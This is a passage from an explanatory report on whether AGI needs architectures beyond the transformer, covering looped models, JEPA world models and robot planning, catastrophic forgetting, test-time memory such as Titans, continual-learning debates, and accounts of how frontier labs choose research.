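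*How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He promised more details. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's depth when it released the model, so outsiders can't calculate the number of layers from his statement. The post's guess is that Astra runs three or four loops. Published looped models have used fewer loops as they have grown, from an average of 32 in a model with 3.5 billion weights to two in one with 20 billion.

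Çelebi (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had published no technical paper on Claude Mythos. Kye Gomez, a programmer outside the company, released code for his guess at the design, which is also a looped transformer. Labs have an obvious commercial motive for secrecy. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its "compute multipliers" give it an advantage that is "hard to replicate". The term presumably covers any method that gets more ability from the same compute, so it could include changes to the architecture. Google has been more open in the past. Its 2024 report on Gemini 1.5 described a mixture-of-experts transformer, but that was several generations before Gemini 4.

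If the reports about Astra are right, its success still counts in favour of transformers. Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that runs a stack of 22 layers twice. An ordinary transformer with 44 layers could do the same computation if its second 22 layers were copies of the first. The same is true of any transformer that loops a fixed number of times. So if looping is Astra's only departure from the standard design, some ordinary transformer, with more layers and the right weights, could also play these games with fewer moves than most people. Any benefit from looping would be in efficiency, such as making those weights easier to find or reducing the resources needed to use them.

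This argument fails if Astra contains some other change that OpenAI has not disclosed and no ordinary transformer could imitate. Nobody outside OpenAI can rule that out, and the same doubt applies to Opus 5, Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Open models don't settle the question either. Kimi K3, whose hybrid design is public, scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 60.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in July, a week after GPT-5.6 scored 97.5% and 92.5%. The two models differ in data, training and compute as well as architecture, so the gap cannot be attributed to K3's less compute-intensive layers.

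A forecaster can at least be fairly confident that the progress on these tests did not come from a replacement for the transformer. The models that failed in March and those that succeeded in September came from the same few companies, and the only reported change of architecture keeps attention. If a replacement were responsible, those companies would have had to keep a large secret well.

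## 2022–2026: systems that learn differently

A language model learns mostly from human text, and its weights stop changing when its developer releases it. Some researchers think AGI will need a system that learns from video or from the results of its own actions, or one that keeps learning while people use it. Developers could build most of these systems from transformers, so if one succeeded, that would not necessarily show that attention was inadequate. But it could mean that scaling today's models was the wrong way to reach AGI.

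### Predicting a description instead of a picture

A world model predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions. In *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, 蒋 (2026) recounts that the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943 that people carry small models of reality in their heads and use them to try out actions in advance. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell complains in the same article that "world model" now stands for everything today's AI lacks, and that nobody has established what such a model should represent.

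In 2022 LeCun made a more definite proposal, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract description of what comes next instead of the pixels. Suppose a video shows a car passing a tree, and a moving leaf is equally likely to make one pixel black (0) or white (1). A network trained to predict pixels with the least squared error does best by predicting grey (0.5), and its average error on that pixel can't fall below 0.25 however much it learns. The error from thousands of such pixels can outweigh the error from misjudging the car. Modern video generators avoid the grey by picking one plausible outcome, but they still have to use part of their capacity to model the leaves.

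Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, built a small JEPA whose workings are easy to follow. An encoder turns each video frame into a vector z of 192 numbers. A predictor takes the current vector and an action, such as a movement of a robot arm, and outputs a guess ẑ at the next frame's vector. Training adjusts both networks to lower the squared distance between the guess and the vector that the encoder produces from the real next frame:

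Prediction loss = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖²

The encoder can lower this loss by leaving the leaf out of the vector, since the predictor then doesn't need to predict what the leaf will do. The description can still be large. In V-JEPA 2, a much larger model that Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) built at Meta, the description of one frame has 360,448 numbers, nearly twice as many as the frame has colour values.

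### Collapse and its remedies

An encoder that can leave out the leaf can also leave out important things like the car. If it gives every frame the same vector, the predictor only has to repeat that vector, and the loss falls to zero even though the model has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. In partial collapse, the vectors vary in only a few directions.

V-JEPA 2 guards against collapse with a second encoder, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the first encoder's. The second encoder supplies the targets, and training cannot directly adjust it to make them easier to predict. This works in practice, but Maes and colleagues note that the theory behind it is limited, because such methods generally do not minimise a well-defined quantity. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) compare the search for safeguards to a game of Whac-A-Mole.

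To avoid collapse, LeWorldModel requires the vectors to form a Gaussian cloud, which is bell-shaped and equally wide in every direction. A collapsed encoder incurs a large penalty because it puts every frame at a single point. Checking the shape of a cloud in hundreds of dimensions is difficult, so the method projects the vectors onto randomly chosen lines and compares the numbers on each line with a bell curve. If the numbers on every possible line form the right bell curve, the whole cloud must be Gaussian. LeWorldModel uses 1,024 lines and adds 0.1 times the average mismatch to the prediction loss.

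Balestriero and LeCun tested this recipe on more than 60 networks, including convolutional ones, which have no attention. Training stayed stable even in a network with 1.8 billion weights. One of the larger transformers reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising what is in a photograph, with its weights frozen and a simple classifier trained on its output.

A JEPA is mostly a training method, despite its name. Both parts of V-JEPA 2 are transformers, as are both parts of LeWorldModel. LeWorldModel also performed competitively when Maes and colleagues replaced its encoder with a convolutional network. If a JEPA reached AGI, LeCun would be right that predicting text was not enough, but the system might still use transformers.

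Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that a perfectly trained LeJEPA can recover the real variables behind a picture, such as an object's position and speed. The recovery is exact, apart from a rotation or reflection. The proof assumes that the variables are independent, have bell-shaped distributions, and change a little at random between frames. Without such conditions, a low loss doesn't guarantee that the description matches the real variables.

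The proof depends on how strongly each encoding of a variable correlates with itself from one frame to the next. If a variable has a correlation of 0.9 between frames, its square has a correlation of only 0.81. Training rewards agreement between frames, so an encoder that distorts the variable does worse than one that outputs it directly.

The same paper proves that, among worlds of this general type, the guarantee holds only for those whose variables follow a bell curve. Many things that matter to a robot don't, such as whether a door is open or shut, or whether a cup is in the gripper or on the floor. The theorem gives good reason to think the method can learn more than superficial patterns, but it doesn't establish that the method will recover the structure of an ordinary kitchen.

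### Planning by searching over outcomes

A JEPA that takes actions into account can plan without further training. It encodes the current camera image and a picture of the goal. A search program then generates many random sequences of actions, and the predictor estimates the encoding each would lead to. The program keeps the sequences that end closest to the goal and generates new ones similar to them. After several rounds, the robot carries out the first action of the best plan, takes a new picture and starts again.

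Assran and colleagues tested this on real robots. They trained V-JEPA 2's encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the model predict descriptions of the hidden parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor with about 300 million weights on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and a record of its movements. Nobody had labelled the clips as successes or failures. The system controlled arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data.

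The comparison was with Octo, a model that learned by imitating recorded robot movements. Each success rate comes from 20 trials, ten in each laboratory:

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
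| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

The box results are odd because a robot has to grasp a box before it can place it. The trials were probably not equally difficult, so the numbers are better for comparing the two models on the same task than for comparing tasks.

Assran and colleagues also planned with Cosmos, an Nvidia video generator they had adapted to the same robot. With Cosmos, the robot never succeeded in picking up and placing an object. Cosmos took four minutes to choose an action from 800 imagined outcomes, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose from 8,000, making it about 150 times as fast per outcome. This supports LeCun's view that predicting pixels wastes computation, at least for planning.

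The experimenters had done some of the planning, though. For the pick-and-place tasks, they gave the robot a picture of the object in the gripper, another of it near its destination, and a third of it in place. The system switched from one picture to the next after a fixed number of steps. The experimenters had also tried several camera positions before finding one that worked.

Longer plans are harder because each prediction becomes the input to the next, so errors accumulate, even when a model predicts in an abstract space. LeCun had made the same objection to language models in 2023. V-JEPA 2 limits the buildup by taking a new observation after each action, much as a reasoning model can limit it by checking its work.

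LeWorldModel has the same limitation. With only 15 million weights, it planned up to 48 times as fast as a JEPA that relies on a large pretrained encoder. It did better than that model at pushing a block into position and slightly worse at moving a cube with a simulated arm. It also learned some rudimentary physics, in that its prediction error jumped when an object teleported but didn't rise significantly when an object changed colour. But it did worse than the models it was compared with in the simplest environment, an agent moving between two rooms, possibly because too little varies there for its representations to spread across all 192 dimensions. Maes and colleagues also acknowledge that it can plan only a short way ahead.

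An amateur's experiment illustrates why that matters. In *LeMario*, Bai (2026) rebuilt LeWorldModel from scratch and trained it on the game Super Mario Bros. The model predicted the next five steps better than strong baselines and could move Mario to within a few pixels of a nearby goal. With a more distant goal, Mario couldn't reliably jump over the first major obstacle. One hobby project proves little, but an accurate model of what each button does is not enough to finish a level. A system also needs to identify which intermediate states are worth reaching, and the distance between two descriptions may be a poor guide to that.

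### LeCun's case from robots and driving

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs to develop world models. At a conference in Paris in July 2026, he argued that language models handle sequences of symbols well but will not lead to real intelligence, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). His favourite evidence is the gap between what these models can write and what robots can do. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, and companies with enormous collections of driving data have not built a car that learns so quickly. Nobody sells a robot that can do the housework, though a ten-year-old can clear a table in a house they have never visited.

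LeCun also says he cannot imagine a system acting as a true agent without predicting the consequences of its actions. A 2024 study offers some support for this point. Researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi journeys. The model could give sensible routes but did badly when it had to take a detour, which suggests it had not learned an accurate map.

The driving comparison is less damaging to language models than it looks, because the teenager has had 17 years of practice at seeing and moving, or about 100,000 hours at 16 waking hours a day. V-JEPA 2 had watched ten times as many hours of video, plus 62 hours of robot footage, and still failed to grasp a box in three-quarters of its trials. So LeCun's method also falls short of human learning. However, a child chooses where to look and touches things, which is more useful experience than watching someone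 else's videos.

The strongest reply comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. GPT-6 Astra is a language-trained model, yet it usually needed fewer moves than people did when its memory was preserved. It could hardly have planned so efficiently without a usable model of what its actions would do. The taxi study therefore shows how one training method failed, but not that language models can't predict consequences.

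The games are small and have fixed rules, while a wet glass can slip in countless slightly different ways, so success in the games is weak evidence that a language model could control a hand. LeCun's case is therefore much stronger if AGI is defined to include physical work than if it covers only what people do at a computer.

The two approaches can also be combined. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder, which was trained without text, to a language model. The combined model had 8 billion weights and achieved the best results for its size on several tests that ask questions about videos. A lab that found text insufficient could add such an encoder to its existing models and keep most of what it had built.

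AMI Labs has revealed little. Michael Rabbat, its vice-president for world models and a co-author of V-JEPA 2, said the company was in a "research and building phase" in September 2026, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). LeWorldModel and the proof about LeJEPA both list LeCun under New York University, and neither lists AMI among its institutions. Both papers are evidence for the approach AMI favours, but nobody outside the company can yet judge what it has built.

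### Why new lessons overwrite old ones

Like a language model, a world model may stop learning once it is released. Continued learning is difficult for both because of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new destroys an earlier skill.

A network with two weights can show how this happens. It multiplies each input by its own weight and adds the results. It has learned weights of (1, 1), so the input (1, 1) correctly gives 2. A developer then trains it only on a new example, in which (1, 0) should give 3. Because the second input is zero, training changes only the first weight, which rises to 3. The network now gives the right answer for (1, 0), but its answer for (1, 1) has changed from 2 to 4.

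The network could have stored both facts, since weights of (3, −1) give both right answers. It forgot the first because nothing in the second round of training protected it. Training on the two facts together would have found those weights, and mixing old examples with new ones, known as replay, is still a common remedy. Developers can also penalise changes to weights that earlier skills depend on, or put new knowledge in a separate set of weights.

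The example doesn't use attention, and any network that stores many skills in shared weights can forget in this way. A replacement for the transformer would therefore solve the problem only if it stored or updated its knowledge differently.

Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", and colleagues at the University of Alberta reported a second obstacle in *Nature* in 2024. When they trained ordinary networks on a long series of image-recognition tasks, the networks gradually became worse at learning new ones. On one series, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. Resetting a few little-used units at a time preserved the ability to learn. This fix is also a change in training, though these networks were far smaller than a frontier model.

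A company that solved both problems would still have practical reasons for caution. If a model learned from each customer, the company would have to store separate weight changes for each one or risk mixing their private information. A malicious user could teach the model something harmful. The model could also lose its safety training along with other things it learned earlier, so the company would need to keep testing it after release.

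### Memories that train while the model reads

Test-time training changes some of a model's weights while the model is in use. In one form, the model trains on a puzzle's worked examples just before attempting the puzzle. In another, a small part of the network keeps updating as the model processes input, while the rest stays fixed.

The delta rule in Gated DeltaNet and Kimi K3 is already a simple case of the second form. Given the key k, the state S returns Sᵀk, which should match the value v. The delta rule changes S exactly as one step of ordinary training would to reduce the error ½‖Sᵀk − v‖². A model with such layers therefore runs a tiny training step on S at every token, although its main weights don't change.

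Ali Behrouz, Peilin Zhong and Vahab Mirrokni at Google extended this idea in *Titans*, a paper from the end of 2024. They replaced the matrix with a small neural network, M, which can store more complicated relations between keys and values. For each token, the network updates its memory in two steps:

Uₜ = ηₜUₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓₜ

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Uₜ

Here ℓₜ is the squared error when the memory recalls the new value from its key, and the gradient ∇ℓₜ is the direction of change in the memory's weights that would increase that error fastest. A surprising token produces a large gradient and so a large change. θₜ scales the change, ηₜ controls how much of the previous update carries over, and αₜ controls how much the memory forgets. The model computes all three from the text.

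For example, a memory might have a single weight of 0 and receive a key of 1 whose value is 10. The squared error is 100 and the gradient is −20. If θ is 0.1, the update is 2, and the memory moves from 0 to 2. If the next token is completely expected, its gradient is 0. With η at 0.5, half of the previous update still carries over, and with α at 0.1, the memory loses a tenth of its content, so it becomes 0.9 × 2 + 1, or 2.8. The carry-over helps the model remember what follows a surprising event, even if the later words are not surprising.

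In 2025, Behrouz and colleagues put Titans into a broader framework called Nested Learning, which treats a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. After training, an ordinary transformer has only two speeds, because its attention responds to every token and its weights never change. Their new design, Hope, adds blocks that update at rates between these two. The slower blocks are meant to preserve what faster ones would overwrite.

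The measured gains are promising. Among models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, a standard transformer had a perplexity of 18.5 (lower is better) on one collection of text. Titans' memory without attention reached 15.6, and Hope reached 15.1. On a set of common-sense tests, the transformer averaged 52.3%, Titans 56.8% and Hope 57.2%. Hope's perplexity corresponds to a loss about 0.2 lower than the transformer's, a far larger difference than the 0.03 that separated the mixtures in Moonshot's comparison.

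These models are small, however, and rankings at one size have often changed at another. The tests also don't measure lasting learning, since a model can predict text well and answer common-sense questions without remembering anything from last month. Titans' memory helps with very long texts, including searches through more than two million tokens, but it works within a single text. A company could save the memory and reload it the next day, but it is still unknown whether the memory would keep improving through months of such use without losing old skills.

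### Is lasting learning a missing requirement?

In a June 2025 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known argument that language models are held back because they can't learn on the job. He imagined teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, sending them away when they made a mistake, and writing instructions for the next student. No instructions would be good enough, because a player has to learn by practising. He thought people are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, notice their failures and make small improvements, and that language models have no good way to do this.

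Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models before he left in January 2026, similarly argues that a model that fails at a problem has no good way to update its knowledge from the failure. He says he would not call a system AGI unless it could work through difficulties and get itself unstuck.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a more fundamental problem in an interview with Patel in November 2025. His main complaint was that models generalise much worse than people, as 机器之心 recounts in *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026). He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said AI was returning to research. He thought more data and compute would still help, but doubted they would bring another transformation. He pictured a superintelligence as something like a very bright and eager fifteen-year-old, who knows little at first but can learn any job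 by doing it.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks lasting learning may be unnecessary. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, he argued that broad training plus what a model can learn from its context might be enough to produce most of the economic effects people expect of AGI. A million tokens is as much as a person might read in days or weeks, and he regarded making contexts longer as an engineering problem. He also expected progress on continual learning.

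Amodei's argument is strongest for programming. A software project records most of what a new employee needs to know, and a model can read those records in minutes. The model can also write notes for its next session and run tests to see whether an old mistake has returned. Astra scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 when its memory was preserved, which also supports his argument.

Patel's argument is more convincing for skills that are hard to put into words, such as a radiologist's. A model could keep notes on every past case, but it would have to work out the pattern again each time or reduce it to a written rule. The notes would also be only as good as the model's judgement of what to record, and the models Epoch AI tested on real work had trouble identifying the important findings.

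A developer can train a new version of a model on data from earlier versions' work. Frontier labs now release models every few months, so an AI worker could improve in steps even if no single version learned on the job. This would help more with skills that many customers need than with one office's habits, and the lab would need permission to use the data.

An experiment could test these views better than further argument. A company could give the same model a job for six months, with full access to its notes and past work, and compare its performance in the first and last months. People doing the same job would provide a baseline for how much improvement to expect. If the model stopped improving after a few weeks while the people kept improving, Patel would have good evidence that notes are not enough. That result still would not show whether the solution was a new architecture or a better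 way to update a transformer.

### Learning from consequences

Sutton objects to training AI to imitate human text at all. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that a language model learns what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent needs to learn what will happen. For example, a weather forecast can be checked against the next day's weather, but a model trained to imitate a forecaster is corrected only when its words differ from the forecaster's.

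He and David Silver, who had led DeepMind's work on game-playing AI, set out the alternative in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They want agents to have long streams of experience instead of short conversations, and to learn more from measurable results in the world, such as a patient's heart rate or a student's exam score, than from a person's opinion of an answer. They also think imitation limits what an agent can discover. A model trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physics in terms of spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. To do better, either model would have had to make predictions, run experiments and see which ideas failed.

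Their best evidence comes from DeepMind's own systems. AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and Go and learned to play both better than any person by playing against itself. AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs that a computer can check, began with about 100,000 human-written proofs and then generated 100 million more by trial and error. But AlphaZero had perfect simulators of its games, which nobody has for a hospital or a school, and AlphaProof began by learning from people.

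Reasoning models support half of their position, since reinforcement learning took the models beyond what imitation had achieved. But the models had learned from human text first, which looks like a useful start. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens that wrote at random would have a 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰ chance of producing one particular 100-token proof. Learning from human text gives a model a reasonable chance of an early success, and reinforcement learning has nothing to reward without one.

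A system that learned language, science and ordinary work entirely from its own experience would strongly support Sutton and Silver's full position. No such system exists yet, and outside games and mathematics it would be short of reliable feedback, as reasoning models are.

### Safe Superintelligence's reported model

In August 2026, reports suggested that Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the company Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, had solved continual learning. A month earlier, SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) had noted that SSI had not released any notable models or research papers.

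Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) described a model that changes its weights while it reads a document. But the evidence consists of several separate claims, most of which do not name SSI:

| Claim | Who made it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| SSI would release its first model in August | Gavin Baker, whose fund invests in SSI | A forecast from someone with a financial interest |
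| A new model would be the year's most important release | Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, another SSI investor | He did not name the model or its maker |
| A lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning | Andrew Curran, a commentator on AI | He called what he had heard unverified rumour |
| A model knew everything a user had written in 15 years | A researcher at the University of Toronto | He did not name the company |
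| SSI's model updates its weights as it reads | Experts whom Globes does not name | No paper, demonstration or test |

机器之心 reported the claims by Casado and Curran within about a day of each other, and observers connected them to Baker's earlier remark. Sutskever did not comment. SSI appears not to have released a model by early December, more than three months after the reports. Companies often miss release dates, so the rumours may still be true, but a forecaster should not count the model as evidence that lasting learning has been achieved.

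Even if the description were accurate, it would not show whether the model had learned anything lasting. A model could seem to know 15 years of someone's writing because it had searched an archive, without changing its weights. It could also update a temporary memory, as Titans does, and discard it afterwards. Outsiders would need to see whether the model kept a new skill for weeks without access to the original material, and whether it also kept its older skills.

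Uri Eliabayev, an AI consultant quoted by Globes, thinks SSI may aim for lean models that need less computing power and improve over time, rather than a replacement for the leading models. Sutskever has also talked about scale. He told Bloomberg in July that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up", and that a large Nvidia computer would let the company do so.

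## 2023–2026: whether frontier labs avoid new architectures

Sutskever is one of several well-known researchers who have left a large company to look for something other than a bigger language model. Some of them say the large companies have become bad places to do this. Their accounts are valuable because outsiders rarely see how a lab chooses its projects, but most of those who give them now run companies that compete with the labs they criticise.

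### What former insiders say

Tworek, who joined OpenAI in 2019 and worked on its first reasoning models, announced his departure in January 2026. A few days later, he told a podcast that high-risk research had become hard to do at OpenAI and that the large AI companies had grown conservative, according to Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* reports his complaint that all the major labs are refining the same transformer technology, and that most users can't tell the best models apart.

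By August he was running his own company, Core Automation. 许 reports in *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年，整个AI研究迅速走向自动化* that he now called the transformer itself the bottleneck on faster progress. He thought economic incentives and the high cost of trying anything else pushed the large labs towards the safest way of scaling.

Llion Jones, who co-invented the transformer and later co-founded Sakana AI, told a conference in San Francisco in October 2025 that he was sick of transformers. In his view, the influx of money and talent into AI has narrowed its research, because investors want returns and researchers fear that a rival will publish first. He recalled that the transformer grew out of informal conversations among colleagues who had time to follow an idea.

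François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, estimated in a June 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had delayed AGI by five to ten years. He said that OpenAI's success had led other labs to stop publishing their best research, and that language models had drawn attention and money away from other AI research.

LeCun's complaint concerns Meta, where he set up a research lab in 2013. After Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed in April 2025, the company brought in Alexandr Wang, head of the data-labelling firm Scale AI, to lead a new superintelligence division, and LeCun began reporting to him. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs in AI, including some in LeCun's old lab. LeCun announced his departure the next month. He later told the Financial Times that Meta's new recruits believed only in language models, which he considers a dead end for superintelligence.

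Meta narrowed its research when it fell behind its rivals on the standard approach. This fits March's account of firms that favour quick and predictable returns much better than it fits Arrow's replacement effect, in which a company avoids a better design to protect its existing profits. Meta was not only behind but also gave its language models away, so it had little to lose if something replaced them. It had also funded LeCun's alternative for years, including V-JEPA 2, the system that planned a robot's movements.

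Tworek, Jones and LeCun all have a financial interest in persuading investors that the large labs are stuck. So does Chollet, who co-founded the research company Ndea. But they did not necessarily adopt their views to raise money. LeCun, for example, criticised language models for years while his employer was spending billions on them.

Selection probably distorts the founders' testimony more than dishonesty does. The frontier labs employ thousands of people, and some will doubt the transformer whether or not the doubt is justified. Those people are the most likely to leave and start a company based on a different idea. Researchers who think transformers are good enough have a strong reason to stay at the labs, which have the compute. We should therefore expect this kind of testimony from founders even if the labs are choosing their projects well.

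Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, disagrees with Tworek. After leaving OpenAI, he argued that AGI needs transformers, large-scale training on text, and reasoning, all of which already exist. Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* presents this as his central claim. If many people who run labs share his view, they may neglect new architectures because they think they already have the right one. That would be a mistake if general intelligence does need a new architecture, but their incentives would not be the cause.

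### The race to release, and what it does to researchers

Tworek's main explanation is competition. A lab has to keep showing that its models are among the best, or it will lose users and struggle to justify what it spends on chips. According to Stellar Moments, a site that summarises podcasts, he sees this as a prisoner's dilemma. If two labs with 100 researchers apiece both moved 20 of them to a long-term project, their next models would be slightly worse, but neither would lose customers to the other. If only one did, it would lose customers. Each lab therefore keeps everyone on the next release, although both might be better off if both did the long-term work.

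But competition also makes missing a breakthrough more dangerous, which is why Gilbert and Newbery expected threatened incumbents to move fast. If users can hardly tell today's models apart, a lab with a clearly better design could attract many of its rivals' users. Competition discourages exploration mainly when the benefits would arrive long after customers had left. A new architecture might take several years to become useful, while labs now release models every few months, so Tworek's argument is plausible. It is weaker for a change that a lab could test and put into its next model.

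He also blames high pay. A researcher with an enormous salary has a lot to lose from a bad year, and a project that will probably fail could cause one. The project may still be an excellent bet for the company, which can spread its risk over hundreds of projects, as Arrow described, while the researcher has only one career. A lab can weaken this effect by judging people on how well they chose and ran an experiment instead of on whether it worked. OpenAI reportedly dropped a holding period on new employees' shares, and The Decoder suggests that people who worry less about losing their shares may take more risks. High pay also gives people the savings to leave and try their idea elsewhere, as Tworek did.

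The way labs divide work among teams is another obstacle. When OpenAI was small, Tworek could move between research directions, but as it grew, teams came to have fixed areas of responsibility. One team can develop a component such as a new position encoding, but a model that keeps learning after release would require changes in how people train it, test its safety and serve it to customers. Henderson and Clark would have expected trouble with this kind of project. A company can get around the obstacle by creating a team for the new design, as OpenAI in effect did for reasoning.

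### Who gets the compute

A researcher in a lab needs a lot of compute to show that a new idea works at scale, but managers want to see that it works before they provide the compute. Tworek thinks many architectures were abandoned this way. The code was hard to write, and even if a small version worked, the researcher still needed approval for a large one and dozens of people to build it.

OpenAI did back Tworek's own best-known project, which led to o1 and o3. Sutskever had told OpenAI's staff in early 2019 that the route to AGI was to train a huge model on all available data and then apply reinforcement learning to it. For a long time, attempts to do this brought no large gains. When an experiment finally showed signs of working, Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the team more GPUs and told them to see whether they could scale it. Tworek recalls that everyone was so excited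 by this that they worked three times as hard.

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Tworek had later asked for more compute and staff for continual learning, and that Pachocki disagreed with his approach and considered the existing language models more promising. The same person who had backed one of Tworek's risky projects turned down another. Even a well-run lab turns down some proposals from senior researchers. Pachocki may have become more conservative as OpenAI grew, or he may have thought the second idea was worse, and the article doesn't show which.

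The same report described researchers outside the main language-model effort who struggled to get resources. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that foundational research still took most of the company's compute. Epoch AI's estimates partly support him. They put OpenAI's 2024 spending on compute at about $7 billion, of which about $5 billion went to research and development. Most of that $5 billion paid for experiments and other research rather than the final training runs of released models.

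OpenAI could therefore afford to explore new architectures. If it had spent 2% of its research compute on them, that would have been $100 million, as much as Core Automation raised in its first round of funding. But "experiments" also includes tests of new data, trial runs for the next transformer and attempts to improve reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's estimate shows that product training didn't use all of the research compute, but it doesn't show how much went to new architectures.

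Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, said in late 2025 that about half of the company's effort went into scaling and half into innovation. This differs sharply from Tworek's account, but "innovation" is a vague term, and a chief executive has an obvious reason to say his company is innovating.

### Chips and software made for transformers

An architecture can also lose because it doesn't suit the available computers. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases where an idea wins because it fits existing hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Its main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at multiplying large matrices. Graphics chips, originally developed for video games, solved this problem. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores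 to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

A good new architecture could fail because it runs poorly on existing chips. Capsule networks, introduced in 2017, were designed to help image recognition deal better with rotated objects and with how parts form a whole. Their operations run reasonably well on ordinary processors, but performance drops sharply on the specialised chips that AI companies use. Hooker estimated that a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and noted that this makes economic sense only if the use it serves lasts more than three years. Manufacturers therefore build chips for the networks that companies already run, which makes those networks even cheaper to run.

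This can hide a better design. If a new network needs only a third as many arithmetic operations as a transformer, but existing software can keep the chip only a quarter as busy, the new network will take a third longer to train. A team that compares training times will drop it unless someone is willing to pay for better software first. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises this worry about text diffusion, which could be better in the long run but has less efficient hardware.

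Researchers have some control over this. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for chips that do not exist yet, which gives manufacturers a reason to build them. Researchers can also adapt the network to existing chips, as the designers of linear attention did. Tworek thinks AI coding agents have now made such work much faster. If a lab can cut the time for an experiment from a month to a day, it can run 30 times as many.

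The hardware lottery is a good explanation of why the whole field stays with transformers, but a poor one of why large labs would be slower than small ones to leave them. Google designs its own AI chips and could fit them to a new architecture, while a start-up usually has to use chips already on the market. Coding agents don't give start-ups an advantage either, since the frontier labs build the best ones and use them before anyone else. Hooker also acknowledges that it is hard to know whether a particular idea would have succeeded on different hardware, so the hardware lottery is not proof that a better architecture exists.

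### A narrower field

The best statistical evidence that companies narrow AI research comes from *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020). The study applies a topic model, a program that infers a paper's topics from its words, to AI papers from a large online archive. It tracks several measures of topic diversity over time and compares papers involving private companies with those from universities. It measures influence through citations and collaborations.

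The diversity of AI research had stopped growing in recent years. Research that involved companies tended to be less diverse and more influential than academic research. Company researchers specialised in deep learning that needed a lot of data and compute, and worked less on other methods, social and ethical questions, and uses such as health.

Klinger and colleagues explain this with economic models of research in general. In one, by Daron Acemoglu, researchers choose between improving the dominant technology and continuing work on an alternative. Work on the alternative benefits everyone if the dominant technology later runs into trouble, but the researchers who do it receive only part of that benefit, so too few choose it. In another, by Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus, firms race towards whichever discovery pays soonest, even when a different line of research would lead to more valuable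 discoveries later. Neither model depends on a firm already earning money from the old technology, so start-ups and professors would make the same choice.

The data predate ChatGPT (the final version is from January 2022). They also track topics rather than architectures, so a move from recurrent networks to transformers might hardly register, since both are deep learning. The difference between companies and universities has an innocent explanation, which is that companies concentrated on deep learning and it turned out to work extremely well. This kind of study can show that a field has converged, but not that it converged too early.

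Secrecy makes it hard to repeat the exercise for the period that matters most. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to delay some papers on generative AI by six months to protect its lead. Chollet seems right to argue that such secrecy slows everyone down, because researchers can't build on results they haven't seen and may repeat experiments that have already failed. The absence of new architectures from the labs' publications is also weak evidence that they have none, because a lab that found one would have more reason to hide it than almost anything else it knew.

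### Risks the labs did take

OpenAI's reasoning models are the most obvious evidence that a frontier lab can back an uncertain idea for years. But they are better evidence that large labs take risks than that they pursue new architectures. Reinforcement learning used the models OpenAI already had, ran on the same chips and improved the same product. Christensen would have called it a sustaining technology, and his theory predicts that incumbents do well at developing such technologies, even when the work is hard.

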